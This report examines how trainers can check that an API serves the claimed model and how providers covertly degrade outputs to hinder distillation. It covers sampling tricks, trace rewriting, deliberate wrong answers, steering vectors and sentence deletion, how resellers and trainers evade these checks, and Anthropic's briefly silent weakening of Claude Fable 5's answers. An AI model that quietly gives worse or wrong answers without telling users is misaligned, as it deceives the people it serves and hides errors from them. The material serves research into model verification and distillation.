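Gao and colleagues could get reference answers by running Meta's published weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the reference has to come from the provider's official interface. A trainer who uses a reseller because the provider won't serve them may have no reference at all. The comparison also assumes that the official interface always uses the named model. If the provider reroutes some requests to another model, the reference will include that model's answers too.

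Testing the teacher is cheap if the trainer has access to a reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option with the frequencies in the reference. With 250 requests, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the four models they examined in detail. An audit costs less than five cents, and building the reusable reference costs up to a dollar more. *KBF* (2026) instead uses obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the claimed model.

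These tests also react to hidden instructions. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, an instruction such as "answer in lower case" made the test flag an unchanged DeepSeek model at least 99 per cent of the time. This is a false alarm about the weights, but a trainer may still want to know, because the instruction would also affect the training data.

Miao and colleagues can also estimate how much of a mixture comes from a substitute. In simulations where half the answers were substituted, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 with 1,000. Both this estimate and the one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) require the substitute to be a model that has already been profiled.

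A dishonest reseller can defeat any of these tests by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. The trainer can make this harder by drawing test prompts at random from the training prompts and sending the same ones to the official interface. The reseller then cannot tell which requests the trainer will compare.

### What stronger evidence costs

Log probabilities give more information per request than text. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities over time. On small open models, this test could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method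 can detect a change, but it can't identify the model without a reference. A reseller could also learn to recognise the "x" request.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine that even its operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and that the customer can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. If the measurement covers the weights and the provider has published the correct value, the customer can confirm that the right model is loaded.

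Cai and colleagues found that this protection reduced the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 15 per cent when it handled one request at a time and by 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once. Chrapek and Copik (2025) report a reduction of 4 to 8 per cent in *Confidential LLM Inference*. The customer still has to trust the chip maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that current designs gave up some resistance to physical attack in return for speed.

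A cryptographic proof of inference can show that particular weights produced a particular output, without requiring trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific weights, and then computes a proof for each answer. An early system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model would take 15 to 24 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes at zkLLM's rate. Part of the speedup comes from a faster chip. *Sable* also doesn't yet keep the weights secret, which the owner of a closed model would insist on.

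| Method | What it can show | Cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | The answers differ from a reference | Cents per audit | A trusted reference |
| Log probabilities | The output probabilities have changed | Cents per year | An interface that returns them |
| Hardware attestation | The machine loaded particular software and weights | About 3 to 15 per cent of output | The provider's cooperation and trust in the chip maker |
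| Cryptographic proof | Particular weights produced this answer | Seconds to minutes of computing per answer | The provider's cooperation and a published commitment |

Attestation and proofs deal only with identity and constancy, so a model with a backdoor can pass both.

### What a fifth of weaker answers does to a student

Suppose a reseller sends a random fifth of requests to a weaker model. The student that best fits the resulting text gives each possible answer the probability $0.8\,q_{\text{strong}} + 0.2\,q_{\text{weak}}$. The opening of an answer often reveals which model wrote it, and the student learns to continue as that model would. About one in five of the student's sampled answers will therefore resemble the weaker model's throughout.

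The loss of accuracy depends on which requests the reseller diverts. Take two made-up models that do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Who answers | 800 easy questions | 200 hard questions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 98 | 83 | 95 |
| Weak model only | 98 | 33 | 85 |
| Weak model for a random fifth | 98 | 73 | 93 |
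| Weak model for all hard questions | 98 | 33 | 85 |

In the last two rows, the weak model answers the same number of questions. Diverting questions at random lowers overall accuracy by two points, and the correct answer usually remains the most common one among similar questions, so a student that gives its most likely answer may avoid much of the harm. Diverting the hard questions lowers accuracy by ten points, as much as using the weak model for everything. On hard questions, the student then trains only on the weak model's answers, two-thirds of which are wrong.

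A check on average quality would often miss the random fifth. A trainer needs about 820 check questions to detect a drop from 95 to 93 per cent four times out of five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With 200, the check would miss the drop more often than not. If all the check questions are hard, the drop is from 83 to 73 per cent, and about 100 questions are enough. Both calculations assume that the trainer knows how the strong model would have scored, and without that figure the trainer could mistake 93 per cent for the score of a good teacher.

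A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model only at busy hours will pass a check run at night, so the trainer should scatter the check questions among the training prompts throughout data collection.

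## Changing outputs so that students learn less from them

A provider can run exactly the model it names and still alter the answers so that they make poor training data. This is anti-distillation, and it has two conflicting aims: people who read the answers should still find them useful, but a student trained on them should do badly. Let $A_T$ and $A_S$ be the accuracy of teacher and student with unaltered answers, and $A'_T$ and $A'_S$ their accuracy with altered ones. The provider wants to

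$$\text{maximise } A_S - A'_S \quad\text{subject to}\quad A_T - A'_T \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss of teacher accuracy it will accept. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a reader may also want to follow the reasoning.

The idea comes from image classification. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced "nasty teachers", which keep their top answer correct but give misleading probabilities to the other classes. This harms students that learn from soft labels, but students trained only on the top answer are largely unaffected. If the teacher returns text, the provider has to alter the text itself. Most research focuses on altering reasoning traces. Commercial providers usually hide these, but the same methods would work on any worked solution.

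Much of this research uses the same two small models, with the 7-billion-parameter R1 distilled model as the teacher and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The usual tests are GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues (2025) introduced antidistillation sampling (ADS), which changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know which student a trainer will use, so it substitutes a small open model, called the proxy student.

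1. The provider measures the proxy's loss on a task it wants to protect, such as mathematics. It calculates the gradient $g$, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights $\theta$ would raise that loss fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a small step $\delta$ in that direction, so this copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. Before each token, the teacher and both copies compute a probability for every candidate token $a$.
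4. The provider adjusts the teacher's score for each candidate and samples the next token from the result.

With $q$ for the teacher's probability, $\pi$ for the proxy's and $c_t$ for the text so far, the adjusted score is

$$\log q(a\mid c_t) + \lambda\,\frac{\log \pi_{\theta+\delta g}(a\mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a\mid c_t)}{\delta}$$

If the original proxy gives a token a higher probability than the worse copy does, the fraction is negative and the token gets a penalty, because training on it would probably help a student. If the worse copy gives the token a higher probability, the token gets a bonus, because training on it would push a student's weights partly in the direction of $g$. $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty and the bonus.

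In a made-up example, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 per cent, "thus" almost 40 per cent and the fragment "raid" 0.01 per cent. Adding −1, +1 and +10 to their respective logits changes the probabilities to about 6, 31 and 63 per cent. Replacing "so" with "thus" does not make the text worse for a reader, but a large enough positive adjustment can make nonsense the most likely choice. Real ADS traces contain such fragments.

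Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, report that ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 87 to 82 per cent and the student's from 57 to 34. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, used the same teacher, student and test but found a much worse trade-off:

| ADS setting | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
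|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.7 | 61.0 |
| Second | 84.0 | 55.7 |
| Third | 78.9 | 50.4 |
| Strongest | 64.8 | 38.6 |

In these runs, the teacher lost about a point for each point the student lost. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much, but the method seems sensitive to its settings. When Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and kept the same $\lambda$, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 per cent. They had to halve $\lambda$ to get it back above 80 per cent.

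### Weighting examples by what they teach

The student in these tests is naive, meaning it trains on every answer equally. The trainer of an adaptive student expects altered answers and adjusts the training to account for them. Allouah and colleagues treat the contest between provider and trainer as a game. The provider chooses what to release, staying close to the original teacher, and the trainer then chooses how much weight to give each released answer.

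Their adaptive student needs a small set of problems with known solutions. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Calculate which change to the student's weights would most reduce its loss on the known solutions.
2. Give each trace in the batch a value $v$, which is high if training on that trace would move the weights in that direction.
3. Train on the batch with each trace weighted in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$.

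If $\eta = 1$ and three traces have values 2, 1 and −1, they get 71, 26 and 4 per cent of the weight. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the naive student.

The provider's best reply has the same form with the sign reversed. It releases an answer $y$ with probability proportional to $q(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}$, and ADS approximates this rule. Putting the two together, the student in effect trains on

$$q(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}\,e^{\eta v(y)} = q(y)\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)\,v(y)}$$

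so with $\eta = \lambda$ the defence cancels out. This holds exactly only if both sides measure value in the same way and the trainer has unlimited answers. In practice the provider's proxy differs from the real student, and weighting can't bring back a good solution that the teacher never wrote.

Allouah and colleagues also tested a cheaper defence, product of experts, which samples each token in proportion to $q^{1-\gamma}\pi^{\gamma}$. If the teacher gives two tokens 80 and 20 per cent, the proxy gives them 20 and 80, and $\gamma$ is one half, both end up at 50. The method holds back whatever the teacher rates much more highly than a weak model does. All accuracies are in per cent:

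| Test and defence | Teacher | Naive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Weighting recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy the student lost under ADS, and roughly 60 per cent of the loss under product of experts. It made no real difference with unaltered answers, so the gain seems to come from undoing the defence. Simple filters helped much less. Discarding traces that contained an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row raised the naive student's accuracy by 2.6 points against ADS and 5.5 against product of experts.

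Training the adaptive student involved no extra queries and no rewriting, so a more determined trainer could probably recover more. But it did require correct solutions, and a trainer who uses part of a trusted check set for weighting needs to keep the rest separate for testing.

### Rewriting finished traces

A second model can also rewrite the trace after the teacher finishes. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for this. Their simplest instruction was to make the trace unhelpful for distillation but keep the final answer.

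They also searched for a better instruction. In each of five rounds, a language model proposed new ones, and the researchers trained three small proxy students on 100 rewritten traces to see which instruction did the most damage. The winner asked for an esoteric, densely technical vocabulary that would be hard for non-specialists to follow. The results on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
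|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 61.3%" is the last student's drop from 74.9 to 13.6, which is 61.3 percentage points. The teacher's measured accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.6 because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The Llama-3.2-3B student still lost 27.5 points when the rewriting model was no larger than the teacher.

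Ma and colleagues tried the obvious countermeasure, which is to paraphrase the traces before training. They used Parrot, a small paraphrasing model, and the student did even worse. It also did worse when training put more weight on the key steps of each trace.

However, the effect may come mostly from removing reasoning rather than from changing vocabulary. Allouah and colleagues examined the optimised GSM8K data that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. Of 5,231 rewritten traces, 72 per cent had five words or fewer. If the published experiments used similar data, most of the rewritten examples contained no reasoning, which would explain why students trained on them scored only a little better than students trained on final answers alone. It would also explain why paraphrasing failed, since a paraphraser cannot restore missing steps.

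Another experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they asked the teacher to write in the difficult style from the start, students did almost as well as with ordinary traces. On MATH, an automated judge rated the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5 and the originals 4.01, so the rewriting may have removed less there. A trainer would immediately notice solutions only two words long.

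### Giving wrong answers on purpose

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested a blunter method. For a random 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the prompts, the provider replaced the teacher's response with a plausible but wrong one, which the same teacher had written on request. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 answers in mathematics, programming and general conversation. MATH-500 and HumanEval+ (a programming test) give percentages, and MT-Bench scores conversation from 1 to 10:

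| Share of wrong answers | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher as customers see it, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| 5% | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75.4 |
| 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |

At the highest rate, customers lost 18 points on mathematics and the student lost about one. With 500 problems, a score has a sampling error of about two points, so the student's changes on mathematics are too small to be meaningful. The student's small loss fits the earlier result that a student can tolerate many randomly scattered errors. Only the conversation score fell steadily, and its judge was the model the student had started from.

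This does not prove that wrong answers are harmless. The student was already a capable model, and Jiang's comparisons use the version trained on unaltered answers as their baseline. If that training taught the student little mathematics, a defence could not have reduced its learning by much.

Jiang tested only a naive student. A trainer could counter the wrong answers by sampling each question five times and taking the majority answer. If the provider decides independently each time whether to answer wrongly, and does so 30 per cent of the time, three or more of the five answers will be wrong for about 16 per cent of questions. At a 5 per cent rate, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. Voting doesn't help on questions that the provider always answers wrongly, just as it doesn't correct a teacher's misconceptions.

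Paraphrasing every answer didn't work. Students scored 66.0, 63.4 and 69.4 on MATH-500 at three strengths of paraphrasing. Removing the reasoning lowered the student's score to 31.4, but it also cut the teacher's score to 12.6. Removing the reasoning from a finished solution shouldn't change its answer, so this filter probably damaged many of the answers too.

### Corrupting the style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change how the teacher reasons without using a proxy or a rewriting model. They start from evidence that distilled models gain much of their reasoning ability by copying the teacher's style. Their method has four steps:

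1. The teacher, Google's gemma-3-12b-it, solves 200 problems normally and again in a chosen style.
2. The difference between its average internal activations in the two cases gives a direction $\hat v$ for that style.
3. While the teacher answers a suspicious customer, the provider adds this direction to its activations, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha\|x\|\hat v$. Scaling by the size of $x$ keeps the push in proportion throughout a long answer.
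4. The style varies from request to request, so the trainer has no single pattern to look for.

The teacher's outputs are written in four styles. "Scratchpad" outputs read like informal thinking aloud, "distractor" outputs digress to an irrelevant problem and return, "dead-end" outputs start with a wrong approach and then correct it, and "jargon" outputs use dense technical language. With all four mixed equally, three of the four students lost about 9 to 11 per cent on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost 6 to 7 per cent across GSM8K and MATH. With the distractor style alone, one student lost up to 32 per cent on GSM8K, although the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other. The effects were much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

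These results don't contradict Jiang's, because paraphrasing keeps the content of a solution, while the distractor and dead-end styles add material that a student then learns to produce.

Paraphrasing the traces with DIPPER, a model that can reword and reorder whole paragraphs, didn't help the students. Rewriting them with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct undid the damage, using a generic instruction to remove irrelevant material and write plainly that didn't mention which styles the provider had used. After rewriting, the distractor, dead-end and jargon traces became easier to learn from, perhaps because they were long and detailed. The rewriting model may also have added reasoning of its own, which would make it a second teacher.

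The defence also depends on the provider recognising the trainer. When the provider altered half of the responses, students did about as well as with unaltered ones, and they did markedly worse only when it altered 75 per cent. A trainer who spreads queries over several accounts, or mixes in data from other teachers, could keep the share of altered responses below that level without knowing the defence exists.

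### Right answers with poor reasoning

While testing ADS, Dao and colleagues found traces that switched language mid-solution or broke down into meaningless fragments but still gave the correct final answer. They call this anti-distillation hacking. Such traces score well on both aims of the optimisation, because the student learns less from them and the teacher's accuracy, which counts only final answers, hardly changes. One ADS trace that Allouah and colleagues printed repeats the word "raid" and then repeats little more than the question. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, estimate that about 59 per cent of an ADS trace has no meaningful content.

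The way researchers score the teacher probably hides some of this. As Ma and colleagues describe Savani's procedure, the evaluator appends "Final Answer" to the trace and lets the model write up to 32 more tokens. The original question is still in the model's context, so the model may get an easy problem right without using the trace. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace leads to it.

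Dao and colleagues' own defence is meant to avoid such damage. It trains a small adapter that adjusts the teacher's scores for each token. One part of the training pushes the scores in directions that should confuse a student, and another keeps them close to the original. The proxy is needed only during this training, so generating answers is faster than with ADS. A batch took 31.5 seconds with the adapter, 89.2 with ADS and 25.8 with the unaltered teacher. When the teacher's accuracy was about 79 per cent, the student scored 47.7 with the adapter and 50.8 with ADS.

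The adapter's traces were more fluent than those from ADS, but their reasoning wasn't clearly better. In a blinded check of 50 GSM8K traces from each method, 36 of the adapter's traces and 31 of the ADS traces were strictly valid, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.33$). More than a quarter of the adapter's traces therefore had some flaw in the reasoning.

A trainer might try to remove bad traces by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Dao and colleagues tested this by discarding the fifth of the traces with the highest perplexity:

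| Teacher's accuracy (adapter / ADS) | Adapter, all traces | Adapter, filtered | ADS, all traces | ADS, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7 / 89.7 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| 83.5 / 84.0 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 79.2 / 78.9 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| 65.1 / 64.8 | 34.2 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

These are single runs, but the filter helped more against the fluent traces than against the ones full of nonsense. One likely reason is that an eleventh "raid" is easy to predict after ten others, so a broken trace can have very low perplexity. Ma and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 2.31 for ADS traces on MATH and 2.33 for the originals. Counting repeated tokens is a better test for this kind of damage.

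### Making the change hard to notice

If a trainer can recognise altered traces, they can discard them or ask again. Hartman and colleagues therefore make detectability part of the problem. They write the provider's task as

$$\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{B}}\;\min_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{A}(\tilde D))\,\big]$$

where $\tilde D$ is the altered data, $\mathcal{A}$ is the trainer's procedure, including any filtering, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the student it produces. The provider has to assume that the trainer will pick the best procedure in $\mathcal{F}$. The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains only data that would pass as unaltered, for example because its KL divergence from the teacher's usual output is below a limit.

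Such a limit protects the provider less than it may seem to. In an ideal test, the chance of missing the alteration after $n$ traces falls roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the divergence per trace. With $D = 0.1$, about 46 traces reduce that chance to 1 per cent, and a trainer may collect thousands. But to run the test, the trainer must know what the unaltered output looks like, and usually doesn't.

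Hartman and colleagues' method, TARS, deletes sentences from finished traces. It targets "thought anchors", the sentences with the most influence on the rest of a solution, which it identifies by measuring the teacher's attention to them from later sentences. Many anchors contain no calculation and only state a plan or express doubt ("Wait, I made a mistake"), so a reader can often do without them. TARS removes up to $k$ sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans and then self-checks. It doesn't change the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same for every $k$, while the student's falls as $k$ rises.

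How well this stays hidden depends on the length of the solution. An automated judge rated coherence, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5:

| Sentences removed, up to | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 4.68 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| 15 | 3.32 | 1.73 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 1.06 |

On short word problems, removing 15 sentences leaves very little text. TARS also raises perplexity. On GSM8K, removing ten sentences raises it to 2.5 times the original, so a perplexity filter might work well against TARS even though it works poorly against ADS. Under simplifying assumptions, Hartman and colleagues prove that detectability grows at most in proportion to the number of deletions. Each deletion leaves a point where the text doesn't quite follow, so more deletions give a detector more to find.

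Another test used a trainer who asks each question four times and keeps the longest reply, hoping to get the one with the fewest cuts. This didn't help against TARS and sometimes made the student worse. Against ADS, asking again and filtering out repetition clearly improved the student.

### Which methods have faced an adaptive student

| Method | Trainer's reply in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
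| ADS | Weighting by learning value | Student recovers most of the loss |
| Product of experts | Weighting by learning value | Student recovers more than half |
| Trace rewriting | Paraphrasing, emphasis on key steps | Defence holds |
| Wrong answers | None | Little harm even to a naive student |
| Style corruption | Paraphrasing | Defence holds |
| Style corruption | Rewriting by a 14-billion-parameter model | Defence fails |
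| Trained adapter | Discarding high-perplexity traces | Student recovers 1 to 10 points |
| TARS | Asking four times, keeping the longest reply | Defence holds |

Trace rewriting and TARS, the two methods that withstood every countermeasure in the table, both remove reasoning from the trace. Weighting and rewording can't restore it because they work only on the text that remains. The natural countermeasure is to fill in the missing steps. Allouah and colleagues cite trace inversion, which trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. No reported test pits either defence against trace inversion or against a capable rewriting model like the one that defeated style corruption. So the two defences may have succeeded mainly because the countermeasures were weak.

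### What a trainer in good faith can conclude

A provider that alters answers to hinder distillation may also alter them for trainers who have every right to use them. Ngo and Chattopadhyay suggest identifying suspicious customers by signs such as an unusually large number of queries in a short time, but an authorised project that collects 10,000 solutions would look much the same. They leave the harm from such false alarms for later work to examine.

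The most common quality filter, which keeps only traces with correct final answers, gives this trainer little protection. It removes deliberate wrong answers, but it keeps every TARS trace whose original answer was right, and a trace full of "raid" passes if the number at the end is correct. A trainer who read a sample would notice the nonsense and the two-word solutions, but might not notice a missing plan or an invalid step in a fluent argument.

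A more direct test is to train one small student on a small batch of the teacher's traces and another on trusted solutions to the same problems, then compare them on a trusted check set. Ma and colleagues used 100 traces and 100 test problems to compare the damage done by different instructions, so a first test can be small. With 100 problems, a fall from 58 to 9 per cent would be obvious, but one from 57 to 52 could easily be due to chance.

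## Silent changes to answers in commercial services

Companies have little reason to announce that they secretly alter their models' answers, so outsiders know of few cases. The best documented, because Anthropic itself described the measure, began on June 9, 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5.

### Two safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers would flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests, and Anthropic would tell the user when this happened.

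The post left out another safeguard, which covered work on building the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed it only in the system card, a 319-page safety document that came with the release. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic mentioned three methods:

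- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding instructions.
- Steering vectors shift the model's internal activations, as in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style corruption.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, trains only a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Neither figure measures how much worse the answers became. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase signs of distress. If it also caused fewer reasoning failures, customers would have found the change harder to notice.

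After a wave of criticism, Anthropic apologised on June 10 and promised to make the safeguard visible. The revised system card of June 11 describes the replacement:

| Safeguard | At launch | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with notice | Unchanged |
| Frontier model development | Fable 5 answers less effectively, without notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with notice |

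The table applies to Anthropic's own apps. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason by default and can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12 after a US government directive, so the silent version was in use for three days at most.

Some press reports confused the two safeguards. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for invisible measures against distillation, but those had been visible from the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 had silently passed requests about AI development to a weaker model. The silent safeguard actually left Fable 5 to answer these requests but made it less effective, and Anthropic introduced the switch to a weaker model as part of the correction.

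By Anthropic's account, then, suspected distillation never led it to silently alter Fable 5's answers. But a trainer could still have collected weakened answers by asking about certain subjects. Someone building a student model for coding might have asked for a distributed training system and saved a solution worse than Fable 5 could normally write.

### Decoy tools, official advice and Google's countermeasures

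The evidence about other silent measures is weaker. In March 2026, source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked, and readers found decoy tool definitions in it. A tool definition gives a model the name of a function it can call and the information that function needs. The decoys would apparently contaminate recorded traffic, so that a student trained on it would learn to call tools that don't exist. The leak shows that Anthropic had written code for this measure, but not how often it ran or whether it affected any student. Decoys also change the material around an answer and may leave the answer unchanged.

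The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies "subtly alter responses", but it isn't entirely clear how sure of distillation a company should be first. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the advice as applying to high-confidence cases. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes two levels:

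- For suspected campaigns, a provider can vary its responses, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct information by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send the customer to a less capable model without notice.
- For confirmed campaigns, it can alter responses without notice.

The difference between the levels matters because an authorised trainer could also show the warning signs, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. The agencies want companies to tell AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators about model changes, but this would not help an ordinary customer flagged by mistake.

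Sending suspects to a weaker model would also make the official interface a less reliable reference for checking resellers. But the advisory is only a recommendation and doesn't show that any company has followed it.

Google has confirmed using countermeasures as well as recommending them. In a report of September 8, 2026, quoted by Search Engine Journal, the company says it has "successfully deployed numerous methods" to make distillation campaigns less useful and to block the accounts behind them. According to SecurityBrief US, some of these campaigns involved more than 100 million prompts across text, images, audio and video. In another report quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google mentions real-time defences designed to degrade the performance of unauthorised student models.

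These statements confirm Google's aim but not its method, which could be withholding reasoning, shortening answers or making them wrong. Each would affect an honest customer differently. Google also claims success but has published no measurements. Search Engine Journal suggests that the same effort might explain the false search results some rank-tracking tools have received, but this is a guess based mostly on timing, and Google hasn't confirmed any connection.

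OpenAI says its measures against distillation include model training, classifiers, API protections and investigations, and that its updated safeguards are closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. A customer can't tell from this list whether OpenAI refuses a flagged request or changes the answer.

### The argument for silence

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces. Together with its traffic estimate, the argument runs roughly as follows:

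1. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time.
2. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so the company can release the model sooner and with few false positives.
3. Few honest users are affected.

Anthropic itself concluded that this was the wrong trade-off. The premises are still worth examining because the September advisory also recommends silence, and other companies may find the reasoning persuasive.

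#### Visible safeguards can be probed

If users see a notice when a classifier flags a request for help with a training pipeline, they can reword the request or split it into smaller questions until the notice stops appearing. Each attempt reveals a little about what the classifier detects, and a program can make thousands of attempts. Without a notice, users have to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be, which is slower and much less certain.

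This premise is probably true. But hiding the notice from attackers also hides it from people whose harmless requests trigger the safeguard. They can't report or appeal the error because they don't know it happened. The provider also loses their complaints, one of the main ways to find out that a classifier is too sensitive.

Silent changes may also work least well against the customers they are meant for. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A company with many accounts can send the same question through several of them and compare the answers, while a lone researcher usually has nothing to compare with. Even a large company might struggle to detect the change if every account it uses gets the weakened version and it has never seen the normal one.

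Anthropic also kept its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible, although people have strong reasons to probe them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this inconsistency and asked why requests about AI research didn't get a classifier like the others. Anthropic answered that a robust classifier takes time to build, but it announced a visible replacement a day after launch. Development time therefore seems a weak reason for keeping the safeguard silent, unless the replacement was much less accurate.

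#### Invisible safeguards can be narrower

A visible safeguard may well have been less accurate. It needs a wide margin, because people will look for its limits and make requests just outside them. An invisible safeguard can be limited to the requests the provider wants to stop. WinBuzzer notes that making the safeguard visible could produce more false positives while the classifiers improve.

Nobody outside the company can check how narrow an invisible safeguard is, or whether it has become wider. Invisible safeguards also make evaluations unreliable, because a low score could reflect either the model's ability or the safeguard. Fable 5's visible safeguards already caused problems for evaluators, which suggests that silent ones would be much worse.

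*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond and let Opus 4.8 retry whatever it refused. The combined score was 93.18 per cent, which put Fable 5 in second place. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56 per cent and the rank to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered at least 37 per cent of the questions after Fable 5 refused them. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92, so a trainer looking only at that index would have missed the problem.

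On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent when Fable 5 did all the work, 17.6 per cent when the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0 per cent overall. The evaluators could separate the two groups because Claude Code had logged each switch, though not in the answer itself. The pass rates imply that about 15 per cent of tasks were switched to Opus 4.8, but the article gives a refusal rate of about 35 per cent, so the two figures probably use different definitions.

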